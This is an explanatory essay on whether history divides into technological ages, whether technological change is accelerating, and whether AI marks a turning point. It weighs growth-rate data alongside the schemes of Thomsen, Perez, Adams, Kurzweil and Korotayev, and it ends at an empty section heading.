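# Technological acceleration, successive technological ages, and AI as a possible turning point

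## Three claims: ages, acceleration and a turning point

Technological acceleration is the idea that technology changes faster and faster, with less time between each major change and the next. Writers who hold this view often divide history into technological ages, each characterized by a technology or group of technologies: a very long age of hunting and gathering, a shorter one of farming, and a much shorter one of industry. Many now add that artificial intelligence (AI) is opening the next age, and in 2026 some even say that the "singularity", a word with several meanings, has already begun.

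This familiar story contains three claims: that history divides into technological ages, that the ages come faster and faster, and that AI begins the next one. People usually make these claims together, but each rests on different evidence, and any one could be true while the other two are false.

History could fall into distinct ages without accelerating, for example if each age lasted about a thousand years. It could also accelerate without falling into ages. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single smooth curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. On the chart in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), growth speeds up over the whole period, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small bumps. His own tests cast some doubt on this smooth picture, because nineteenth-century growth was faster than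 his model predicted from earlier data. AI could transform society as deeply as farming did even if the pace of change had been flat or falling for a century before it arrived. It is also possible that history has accelerated up to now and that AI will turn out to be one more large industry within the industrial age.

In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), the economist Max Roser combines the claims of acceleration and a turning point without dividing history into ages. His timeline starts with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Our ancestors took another 2.4 million years to control fire; several thousand years separated farming, writing and the wheel; and only 66 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. Roser then argues that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so a technology that adds to the world's stock of intelligence,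 as AI might, could compress decades of change into a year. This argument rests on what AI does, so its strength would be the same if the timeline had shown a steady pace since the Stone Age. The timeline alone gives no reason to pick out AI rather than, say, gene editing as the next great change.

### Growth rates, doubling times and what counts as acceleration

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity changes over a period, usually a year. An economy that produces 100 units this year and 102 the next has grown by 2%. At the same rate, it produces 104.04 units the year after, rather than 104, because the 2% now applies to 102. This compounding has a large effect over decades. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* explains a shortcut called the rule of 70, which says that the doubling time in years is roughly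 70 divided by the annual growth rate in per cent. At 2% a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years, going from 100 units to 200, 400 and then 800.

This is exponential growth, which is easy to mistake for acceleration because the yearly increases keep getting bigger. The economy adds 2 units in its first year and about 16 in the year after it reaches 800, but its growth rate and doubling time stay the same. Acceleration in the strict sense means that the doubling time gets shorter. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the second 20 and the third 10, growth rises from 2% a year to 3.5% and then to about 7%, and the economy reaches 800 after 65 years instead of 105.

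Change can be fast without accelerating, and it can accelerate while still slow. An economy whose growth falls from 7% a year to 5% is decelerating but still changing quickly. One whose growth rises from 0.1% to 0.3% has tripled its rate, but hardly anyone living in it would notice. Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half, although the population kept rising.

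The two imaginary economies above look similar on an ordinary chart. Plotted for long enough, each gives a line that lies almost flat and then shoots upward, which economists call a hockey stick. A hockey stick on an ordinary chart is therefore no evidence of acceleration, since even steady 2% growth produces one given enough time. For this reason economists often use a logarithmic (or ratio) scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. On this scale, growth at any constant rate appears as a straight line, with a steeper line for a higher rate, and acceleration appears as a line that bends upward.

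Averages can also hide acceleration. According to CORE Econ, output per person in China rose from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010. That is an increase of 814%, or an average of 4.52% a year with compounding. Dividing 814% by fifty years gives about 16% a year, which is far too high because it ignores compounding. At a constant 4.52%, output per person would have doubled every fifteen and a half years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the next took 13. Growth therefore accelerated, which the average, though correct, doesn't show.

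When economists measure humanity as a whole, they most often use gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. It is the global version of gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up a country's final goods and services at their market value. GWP is a crude gauge of technology. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* lists some of what GDP leaves out, including free time, meals and childcare that a household provides for itself, and damage to nature. The omissions can be large. Indonesia's official growth averaged 7.1% a year between 1971 and 1984, but only 4.0% after subtracting the oil, forest and soil that the country used up. By the rule of 70, output doubles in about ten years at the first rate and in seventeen or eighteen at the second.

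No national accounts exist for the distant past, so scholars have to estimate output. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines three datasets to reach back to the year 1: World Bank figures from 1990 onward, growth rates from the Maddison Project (which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison) back to 1820, and Maddison's own estimates before that. Roodman starts earlier, in 10,000 BCE, with $1.6 billion, which is four million people times $400 each, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. Very few people have made such estimates carefully. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for a book on the long-term future, identifies only two candidate datasets for long-run world growth, and one of them combines population estimates with Maddison's income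 figures. Much of this work relies on a population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

### The agricultural and industrial revolutions

Almost every version of the story emphasizes the agricultural and industrial revolutions. For most of their existence, people lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues (2021), in *Let's go fishing*, report that people then domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, and that the earliest domestic cereals date from about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. The word "revolution" is misleading because the change was slow. Wild cereals scatter their seed when it ripens, and it could take 2,000 to 4,000 years of cultivation before wheat, barley and rice reliably kept their grain on the stalk. Thousands more years could pass before a society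 lived mainly from farming, so people living through the change probably didn't notice a new age beginning.

The first effect of farming was population growth. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, describe the dominant view among researchers that women had children at shorter intervals, births more than made up for any rise in deaths, and populations grew even while health got worse. The claim about worsening health does not hold everywhere. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* points to a growing body of research finding that, in many regions, the bodies and diets of foragers and farmers differed much less than the classic studies suggested.

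There were clearly far more people after several thousand years of farming, but how sharply the growth rate rose is in some doubt. This matters for anyone who treats farming as a jump in the pace of history. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* combines evidence from cemeteries and radiocarbon dates, and links the arrival of farming to major population growth followed by collapses. But *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers*, which also uses radiocarbon dates, finds no lasting upswing from farming across its study area between 12,000 and 6,000 years ago, only short bursts on top of a steady exponential rise that had begun earlier. The evidence on foragers is weak too. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, argue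 that archaeological traces are too coarse to register the growth that observers have recorded in living forager groups.

DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course in economic history, that better technology in the farming age led to "more people, not good and not better lives". Economists call the mechanism the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who described it in 1798. A better plough or crop raises the harvest. For a while everyone eats more, so more children survive. The larger population then has to share the same land, and income per person falls back to where it started.

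In England, the Malthusian trap worked in both directions. Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) cites economic historians' reconstructions in which the Black Death cut the English population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in the three years after 1348. The survivors gave up the worst land, and their average income rose from about £800 a year to nearly £1,200 by the end of the century. Between 1450 and 1650 the economy more than doubled in size, but the population grew just as fast, so the average person gained nothing. Technological progress before the industrial revolution therefore shows up mainly in population growth rather than in income per person.

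The industrial revolution, the move from muscle and handwork to machines and fossil fuel, broke this link. Its starting date depends on what one counts. According to Our World in Data, population and income per person in England began to rise together around 1685. Girardi, in *Economic growth lecture notes*, dates growth in the West to the decades after the 1750s, with a marked speed-up after the 1850s. CORE Econ's charts show growth taking off in Japan around 1870, and in China and India only in the second half of the twentieth century. Average income in England has risen 24-fold, from about £1,200 in the centuries after the Black Death to about £29,000 today.

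The effect on the world's growth rate is just as plain. In Roodman's series, world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $741 billion in 1820, not quite nine doublings in almost 12,000 years. By 2019 it had reached $73.6 trillion, between six and seven more doublings in two centuries, and the most recent doubling took 19 years. HumanProgress, a website that campaigns for free markets, gives growth rates for shorter periods. It attributes the nineteenth-century rise to free markets and trade, but the figures alone cannot establish that. The doubling times below are calculated with the rule of 70.

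| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | about 0.3% | about 230 years |
| 1820–1900 | 1.3% | about 54 years |
| 1900–2018 | slightly more than 3% | about 23 years |

World output accelerated at least between 1500 and some point in the twentieth century, but that does not mean it is accelerating now. OpenStax's *The Relatively Recent Arrival of Economic Growth* reports that output per person in the leading industrial countries has grown by an average of about 2% a year over the last two centuries. At that rate it doubles roughly every 35 years, which is very fast compared with any earlier period, but an average does not show acceleration. Total world output grew faster than this partly because population was also rising. Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?* reports that since 1950 average income has grown 4.4-fold and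 population about threefold, so total output has grown roughly thirteenfold. Poorer countries were also catching up with richer ones, a source of growth that ends once they have caught up. Roodman finds that world growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts from earlier history.

### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The best-known current AI systems are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Human-level AI loosely means a system that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person, though writers disagree about the exact threshold. Superintelligence means a system that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Predictions of a new age often shift between these three. The difference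 matters because a tool that helps a scientist write code would affect the growth rate quite differently from a machine that replaces the scientist.

The evidence on ages has to show whether the boundaries between them come from the historical record or from the historian's choice. One test is whether two scholars who started from the same facts would place the boundaries at the same dates. The claim of acceleration depends largely on what is supposed to be speeding up, because inventions, population, total output and output per person have not moved together. It also matters whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps between steady rates, and whether the acceleration stopped at some point in the last century.

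If AI brought a change on the scale of farming or industry, the doubling time of world output would presumably fall sharply again, from about twenty years to a few years or less. What steps could lead from AI to that fall, and what might slow it down? How far should anyone trust the feeling that a new age is beginning?

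## How history is divided into technological ages

The best-known division of history by technology, into a Stone Age, a Bronze Age and an Iron Age, began as a way to arrange a museum. In 1816 the Danish antiquarian Christian Jürgensen Thomsen took charge of the Copenhagen collection that later became the National Museum of Denmark, and by 1825 he had sorted its oldest objects into these three ages. Earlier scholars had proposed the same order, but only as a general story of progress, which gave no way to date a particular pot or brooch. Thomsen dated objects by what they were found with. If a style of pot kept appearing beside bronze swords and never beside iron ones, he assigned it to the Bronze Age. Jens Jacob Worsaae, a Danish archaeologist, later confirmed the order by excavation, since the lower layers of undisturbed ground are normally older than the ones above them.

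Few later schemes have passed a test like that. Thomsen's claim was also modest. It concerned the material of tools and weapons, and did not imply that bronze made Bronze Age society what it was. However, his criterion stops distinguishing periods well before the present. Archaeologists generally end the Iron Age when written history takes over, but the world still uses more and more steel, as the historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* (2008), so by Thomsen's criterion the age has never ended.

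### Energy, work and industrial revolutions

The American writer Lewis Mumford extended the idea into modern times by classifying periods by their energy sources as well as their materials. His *Technics and Civilization* (1934) divides roughly the last thousand years of Western technology into three phases. The eotechnic phase used wind, water and wood. The paleotechnic phase, from about 1750, used coal and iron, and the neotechnic phase uses electricity and new alloys. Mumford let the phases overlap, and he traced modern technology to the Middle Ages, above all to the mechanical clock, so the industrial revolution is less of a beginning in his scheme than in most others.

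The sociologist Daniel Bell classified societies by the work people do. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), he described a society in which most people provide services rather than make goods, and in which theoretical knowledge matters more than machinery. Alvin Toffler's bestseller *The Third Wave* (1980) has a similar sequence of farming, industry and information. Toffler dated the third wave in the United States from about 1955, because white-collar and service workers first outnumbered blue-collar workers in that decade. One advantage of this approach is that researchers can check such claims against census data. But a change in jobs may be weak evidence of new technology. As factories need fewer workers and people grow richer, more people work as nurses, teachers and cooks, and a country can become "post-industrial" while producing more goods than ever.

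*The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), by World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab, divides modern history into four industrial revolutions. The first began in the late eighteenth century with steam and mechanised production, the second brought electricity and mass production, and the third brought electronics and computers. Schwab says the fourth, in which digital, physical and biological technologies merge, is under way now. He distinguishes it from the third by its speed, breadth and effect on whole systems. These are differences of degree, and someone who thinks computers are still spreading could reasonably treat the fourth revolution as part of the third.

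### Long waves and Perez's five revolutions

In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied statistics on prices, interest rates and production in Western countries and found what he took to be waves lasting about half a century. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later attributed these waves to innovations, which he argued arrive in clusters because the first successful entrepreneurs attract imitators. In his account, their investment produces a boom, which fades as the new products become ordinary and older firms fail.

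Carlota Perez developed the most detailed modern scheme of technological ages. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), she places her work in the tradition that follows Schumpeter. She defines a technological revolution as a cluster of related technologies together with a new "techno-economic paradigm", a shared understanding of how best to use them. Mass production, for example, combined assembly lines and cheap oil with a way of organising firms that managers in quite different industries copied.

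Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) summarises Perez's account of how money drives each technological revolution through two periods. In the installation period, speculators invest heavily in the new technology and build its infrastructure, but they also create a financial bubble and widen inequality. The crash that follows forces governments to regulate finance and steer capital back towards practical uses. In the deployment period, producers rather than speculators lead the investment, the technology spreads widely, and growth is broad and stable until markets are saturated. The cycle takes 50 to 60 years. For mass production, Perez puts the crash in 1929 and the deployment period in the long boom after the Second World War.

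The website You On AI's *Five Great Surges* gives her starting dates. The intervals in the last column are simple subtraction.

| Start | Opening event | Age | Years to the next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Arkwright's cotton mill | Industrial Revolution | 58 |
| 1829 | Stephenson's *Rocket* locomotive | Steam and railways | 46 |
| 1875 | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 33 |
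| 1908 | Ford's Model T | Oil, the automobile and mass production | 63 |
| 1971 | Intel's microprocessor | Information and telecommunications | 55 so far |

The intervals between Perez's revolutions average 50 years and show no lasting trend. The first three got shorter by 12 or 13 years each time, so someone drawing up this table in 1908 might have expected the next revolution before 1930. It came in 1971, after the longest interval in the table. Perez's scheme is therefore a serious example of dividing history into technological ages without finding acceleration.

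It is harder to say whether the waves are real. Five cases, one of them unfinished, are very few from which to establish a regular cycle, and the theory is flexible enough to include cases that fit poorly. Mathews (2012), for example, classifies the surge of investment in renewable energy as a "secondary surge" within the fifth wave rather than the start of a sixth revolution. That may be right, but a theory that allows secondary surges can accommodate almost any new industry without starting a new age. Perez's account is probably more useful for describing how finance and new technology interact than for dating technological ages.

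### General-purpose technologies

Another approach is to date each age from the arrival of one of the few technologies that matter most. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions easier in the industries that use it. Electricity is a standard example. It reached nearly every workplace and home, became cheaper and more reliable over decades, and made possible inventions such as the refrigerator and the computer.

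Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, expand the criteria to six. The most important addition is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. This rules out the felt-tip pen, which the economic historian Alexander Field had mockingly offered as a general-purpose innovation, because a pencil can usually replace it. They test electricity by imagining that it is removed and people use the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could stand in for telephones, but the internet would have no substitute.

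A technology can meet all six criteria without disrupting the economy. Bekar and colleagues classify the laser as a general-purpose technology, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use. It fitted into existing ways of working, so the economy did not have to reorganise. They therefore define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics and treat the economic effects as a separate question. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, instead include a lasting effect on the whole economy in their definition. Yet they find that US productivity tended to grow more slowly during the eras of electrification and information technology than at other times, so an age that begins with a general-purpose technology need not begin with faster growth.

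The usual short list of general purpose technologies has three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity, and information and communication technology. *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), from the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, gives seven examples. One is the discipline of chemical engineering, and three (semiconductors, digital technology and the internet) would all fall under information and communication technology on the short list. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's *Economic Transformations* (2005) lists 24 over the past 10,000 years, beginning with the domestication of plants and animals.

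The entries on this longest list get closer together towards the present. About ten, including writing, bronze, iron, the water wheel and the printing press, fall between the first farmers and the eighteenth century. Six more run from the factory system and the steam engine to electricity, and the twentieth century has seven, from the automobile to biotechnology. There was roughly one every thousand years before the steam engine, and one every fourteen years in the twentieth century.

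Part of this shortening comes from how the technologies are counted. The steam engine, the railway and the steamship are separate entries, as are the internal combustion engine, the automobile and the airplane. But the domestication of animals is a single entry, although people tamed sheep and horses thousands of years apart. Merging the recent entries would make the shortening less steep, and so would splitting the ancient ones. The intervals would probably still shorten, because even five or six broad technologies in 250 years is a much higher rate than ten in ten thousand.

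The dates are also uncertain. According to Bekar and colleagues, a general-purpose technology rarely emerges at a single date, because it begins crude and narrow and acquires its other characteristics gradually. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, so one could date its arrival anywhere in those forty years. That range is longer than an interval of fourteen years.

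Edgerton doubts that the categories are sound. He asks why we should choose the steam engine rather than the heat engine, which would include petrol engines, diesels and turbines. He also asks where electricity stops and information technology begins if electricity includes radio and television. Bekar and colleagues reply that every classification has unclear edges. Economists, for example, find it useful to distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, although no exact number of firms separates them. This is a good defence of using the concept to build theories of growth. It is a much weaker defence of counting the technologies and measuring the gaps between them, because the count depends on the unclear cases.

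### Where the boundaries fall

These schemes match most closely in the late eighteenth century. Mumford, Perez and Schwab use different criteria, but all three begin a period in Britain within a few decades of each other.

After that the agreement weakens. Perez's age of steel and electricity runs from 1875 to 1908, when the age of the automobile begins. Jovanovic and Rousseau date electrification from 1894 to 1930. Bekar and colleagues reject that end date because most new inventions still depend on electricity. Edgerton cites another account that dates electrification from 1895 to 1940 and "motorisation" only from 1941, 33 years after Perez's automobile age began. These writers disagree about how many power stations or cars it takes to make an age, not about when they were built or sold.

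The same uncertainty explains why the present can be Mumford's third phase, Toffler's third wave, Schwab's fourth revolution and Perez's fifth. Each writer counts something different, so the numbers don't contradict each other, but "the next age" means little until someone states the criterion. The economist Robin Hanson dates his growth modes from the growth rate of the economy, which avoids choosing a machine.

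Thomsen's order also fits some regions better than others. It works well for Europe and the Near East, with a Copper Age added in some places, but much of sub-Saharan Africa went from stone to iron without a bronze age. No indigenous society in the Americas developed an iron economy before Columbus, and archaeologists there normally use a different sequence of five periods. The Maya built large cities and kept written records while working mainly with stone tools, so classing them as a Stone Age society would give a badly misleading picture of how they lived.

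### The atomic age and the space age

People also name ages while the technology is still new. Edgerton quotes an analyst who in 1948 counted three industrial revolutions. The third, based on electrification, automatic machinery, air transport and radio, was still under way, and the analyst expected atomic energy and supersonic flight to bring "an even more staggering fourth Industrial Revolution" soon. Nearly seventy years later, Schwab called a different set of technologies the fourth industrial revolution, and the one predicted in 1948 was no longer counted.

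Nuclear power came into use but did not reorganise the economy. In the 1950s Britain had the most ambitious civil nuclear programme in the world. Edgerton reports an estimate that its second generation of reactors, built from the 1960s, cost about £2 billion more in 1975 prices than a rival design would have. Supersonic travel was no more successful. Airlines said they could not make a profit on Concorde even if they were given the aircraft, and British Airways and Air France got theirs more or less for nothing.

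Edgerton says that civil space missions had no economic use until fairly recently, so their defenders pointed to spin-offs such as the non-stick frying pan. But the chemical company DuPont had invented Teflon in 1938, and a French firm was selling Teflon pans in 1956, a year before the first satellite. Edgerton concludes that rockets and atomic power may well have made the world poorer overall. He bases this on judgement rather than a full calculation, and satellites have become much more useful since the decades he has in mind.

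A military historian could sensibly begin an atomic age in 1945, even though an economic historian would not. Nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers, and the United States spent nearly $6 trillion on them and their delivery systems between 1940 and 1996, about a third of its defence budget. Edgerton usually judges a technology by how much people use it, but he concedes that this test fails for a weapon whose purpose is to deter.

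The names "atomic age" and "space age" came from spectacular demonstrations, the destruction of a city and a rocket launch, years before anyone could know how the technologies would affect ordinary life. Edgerton suspects that the standard lists of great technologies reflect this sort of publicity more than any analysis of the technologies' effects. Later histories also tend to leave out the announced ages that never arrived, which makes such announcements look more reliable than they have been.

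### Edgerton's objection: invention is not use

More broadly, Edgerton objects that historians date technologies by their invention, when most people are still using something older. Most accounts define the industrial revolution by steam power, yet steam provided a larger share of the world's power in 1900 than in 1800. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. In an interview with Oxford University Press, he says the use of horses on American farms peaked around 1915, seven years after the first Model T. According to a London Review of Books review of *The Shock of the Old*, the German army had 1.2 million horses in 1945, and animals supplied more power in India than all mechanised sources combined as late as 1981.

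Even widespread use does not prove that a technology is important, because people might have managed nearly as well with something else. Most offices use paper clips, for example, but they could use staples instead. The economic historian Robert Fogel applied this reasoning to American railways by estimating the cost of transport by canal and wagon instead. He found that railways added less than 5% to output in 1890. The American economy was growing so fast that, without railways, it would have reached its 1890 level of output in 1891 or 1892. This finding is a problem for schemes that include an age of railways.

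Those who defend the importance of railways reply that railways also stimulated engineering, steelmaking and the telegraph, which a comparison of transport costs leaves out. Edgerton is sceptical of such arguments because people tend to make them, with little evidence, for technologies they already consider fundamental. The reply is still reasonable in principle, since the idea of a general-purpose technology rests on these indirect effects, and a comparison for a single year may miss inventions that come decades later. But the effects can support a claim about a technological age only after someone has measured them.

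A better answer to Edgerton is to date ages by use. Perez already does this in part, because her deployment period comes decades after the opening invention. A historian could go further and begin the age of electricity when, say, half of all factories or homes had it. The ages would then start later, and at different times in different countries, and they would overlap a good deal. Edgerton does not object to this in principle. He told OUP that history needs studies of both invention and use and should not confuse the two, and in strategy+business' *Technology and Its Discontents* he denied believing that "the new doesn't matter".

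What one wants to explain also matters. A count of horses in 1945 shows how people lived and fought that year, but not that tractors and lorries had been replacing horses for decades. New technology at the leading edge is relevant to the claim of acceleration even while few people have it. But if an age begins when a technology shapes the economy and society, Edgerton's objection seems largely right, and invention alone is not enough to begin one. The inventors do not necessarily gain the most, either. Edgerton observes that many of the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, such as Japan and China, grew mainly by adopting technology from elsewhere.

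### Do machines make history?

Naming a period after a machine suggests that the machine created it. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. Karl Marx gave the most famous statement of this view in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill produces one with industrial capitalists. Scholars disagree about how literally he meant it.

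Similar machines have existed in very different societies, which makes it difficult to divide history by technology alone. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States under Franklin Roosevelt all had mass production. During the Cold War, some writers expected technology to make the capitalist and socialist systems converge, but the Soviet system collapsed instead.

The machines themselves also depend on choices. Edgerton argues that aircraft designers moved from wood to metal between the world wars largely because they believed metal was the material of the future, not because wood had proved inferior. Britain later built the Mosquito, one of its most successful wartime aircraft, out of wood. In the early years of the twentieth century, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than either steam or electric cars, and electric cars dominated in Chicago. Mumford concluded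 more generally that moral, economic and political choices produced the industrial economy, and that different choices could produce a different one.

These examples don't refute a weaker form of determinism, which the economist Robert Heilbroner defended in his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*. He argued that technologies appear in an order that people can't change very much. Nobody could have built a steam-mill before learning to work metal accurately, or an electronic computer before learning to use electricity. Different inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, which suggests that the next step depends more on existing knowledge than on any one person. Once a technology exists, it makes some ways of organising work much cheaper than others, and societies that refuse it may lose out to those that don't.

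On this view, technology limits what a society can do and makes some outcomes more likely, but leaves much undetermined. Perez's theory fits this view. She writes in her paper on paradigms that the social and economic context shapes the rhythm and direction of innovation, and in her model the turning point after a crash depends on what governments do. The wheel in the ancient Americas is a simpler example. Potters in what is now Mexico made small clay animals with working wheels, so the idea was available. But the region had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and nobody there used wheels for transport until the Spanish arrived.

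## Acceleration measured by milestones: Adams, Kurzweil and their critics

If technological ages are arriving faster, the gaps between major turning points should get shorter towards the present. One way to check is to list and date the turning points, then measure the gaps. The American historian Henry Adams attempted something like this in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished in 1909. His brother Brooks published it in 1919 in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

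### Adams's law of squares

Adams took his central idea from the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, who had studied how substances pass between phases such as ice, water and steam. Adams treated human thought as such a substance. In his scheme, thought spent a very long time in a religious phase, changed abruptly around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and then stayed in a mechanical phase until about 1900. An electric phase had just begun, and an "ethereal" phase would follow it, named after the ether, the medium that many physicists still believed filled empty space.

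Adams then needed a rule for how long each phase lasts. He first considered gravity, because a comet speeds up as it falls towards the sun, but a comet's acceleration was too slow to match society's. He reckoned that society had a thousand times more power available in 1900 than in 1800, which is about ten doublings in a century. So he chose a steeper rule, the "law of squares", under which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, and the square root of 300 is a little over 17, so the electric phase would end in 1917. The ethereal phase would last about four years and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

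Adams's square-root rule can't be a real law of history, because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months makes the electric phase last five years instead of seventeen. The ethereal phase then lasts less than eight months and ends in 1905, four years before Adams finished his essay. In centuries, the mechanical phase lasts 3 and the electric phase about 1.7, which takes it to 2073. In millennia, the mechanical phase lasts 0.3. The square root of a number below one is larger than the number itself, so the electric phase lasts almost 550 years, and history slows down instead of accelerating.

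The rule doesn't give an end date either. Repeated square roots approach one but never fall below it, so the four-year phase is followed by phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on forever. Adams got 1921 because he chose to stop at the ethereal phase. However, he presented the formula as a first guess and left it to physicists to find a better one.

A rule based on ratios avoids both faults. If each gap is the previous gap divided by 2.67, the unit of time makes no difference and the gaps add up to a finite total. For example, a gap of 100 years is followed by gaps of about 37, 14, 5 and 2 years, and infinitely many such gaps fit into the next 60 years. Most later work on milestones has found a similar pattern.

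### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known modern theory of accelerating milestones comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present, and he proposes his law to explain why it will be different.

Kurzweil explains acceleration through feedback, in which better tools help people make better tools. In his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas modern computers work out many details of their successors. Growth is exponential because each improvement multiplies what technology can do instead of adding a fixed amount.

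Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. But as it levels off, the pressure to find a replacement grows. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes much smaller or faster, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counts five such stages in computing, beginning with electromechanical calculators, and argues that their S-curves together form one long exponential curve.

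Kurzweil (2005) claims in *The Singularity Is Near* that people replace their fundamental technical approaches faster and faster, and that this "paradigm-shift rate" doubles every ten years. He calculates that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. These figures come from the assumed doubling, not from a separate measurement of progress. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by about a thousand, which happens to be the factor Adams had claimed for the nineteenth century.

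The last step extends the law beyond technology. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed:

1. physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms;
2. biology, with information in DNA;
3. brains;
4. human technology;
5. the merger of technology with human intelligence;
6. the spread of that intelligence through the universe.

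Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, and does so faster. Kurzweil compares the most advanced mammals, which added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, with computers, whose capacity was roughly doubling every year.

The feedback is real, and computing is a good example, but the rest of the law is much less secure. When an S-curve levels off, a successor may not be ready. Airliners got faster for decades, for example, but no airline has replaced Concorde with anything as fast. Simple feedback also gives a constant growth rate, so Kurzweil needs another reason for the rate to rise. He suggests that a successful industry attracts more and more money, but its share of the economy can't keep growing for ever. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes Kurzweil as treating the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The steps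 above might make continued progress likely, but they don't prove that a singularity must follow.

Kurzweil's historical evidence for the law is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the years from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

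To address the worry that he had chosen events that fit, Kurzweil drew another chart from fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists disagree about which events matter and when they happened, so the points spread into a band, but the band has much the same slope.

### Two lists and one curve

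Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, makes the most careful analysis of such lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), using two of them. Theodore Modis, a forecaster working in Switzerland, compiled the first in 2002, and Kurzweil used it for one of his charts. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second in Moscow at almost the same time. Modis and Panov didn't know of each other's work and had no sources in common.

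The two lists share only one milestone with roughly the same name and date, the origin of life four billion years ago. Only Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan. Panov's list ends with the collapse of the Communist bloc. He was a physicist in Moscow in 2003, which may help explain why he placed that event alongside the rise of the apes.

Korotayev turned each gap into a rate by dividing 1 by its length in years, so a 50-year gap gives 0.02 milestones a year. He then looked for the equation that best fits the rates. In the table, *t* is the year.

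| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of milestones | 27 | 20 |
| First milestone | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
| Last milestone | Internet and human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |
| Milestones per year | 2.054 ÷ (2029 − *t*) | about 1.9 ÷ (2027 − *t*) |
| Share of variation explained | 99.89% | 99.91% |

The first equation gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in 1829 and one per year in 2027. In 2029 it divides by zero, and the rate becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola; an exponential would keep rising without ever becoming infinite. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil printed a hyperbola in his book to illustrate a mathematical singularity, a few pages after a chart of the same shape, but still called the trend in the chart exponential. Kurzweil's date for the singularity,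 2045, doesn't come from fitting this curve.

Korotayev says he seriously doubted both lists, including the choice of events and many of the dates, until he saw how closely the two equations agreed. The agreement is striking, but the percentages overstate its precision. The gaps range from billions of years to a few years, so an error of a factor of two in one gap is barely noticeable. The singularity date is also much less certain than the curve as a whole. Moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to the points for early life, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004 instead of 2027.

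### Why Korotayev and Modis expect a slowdown

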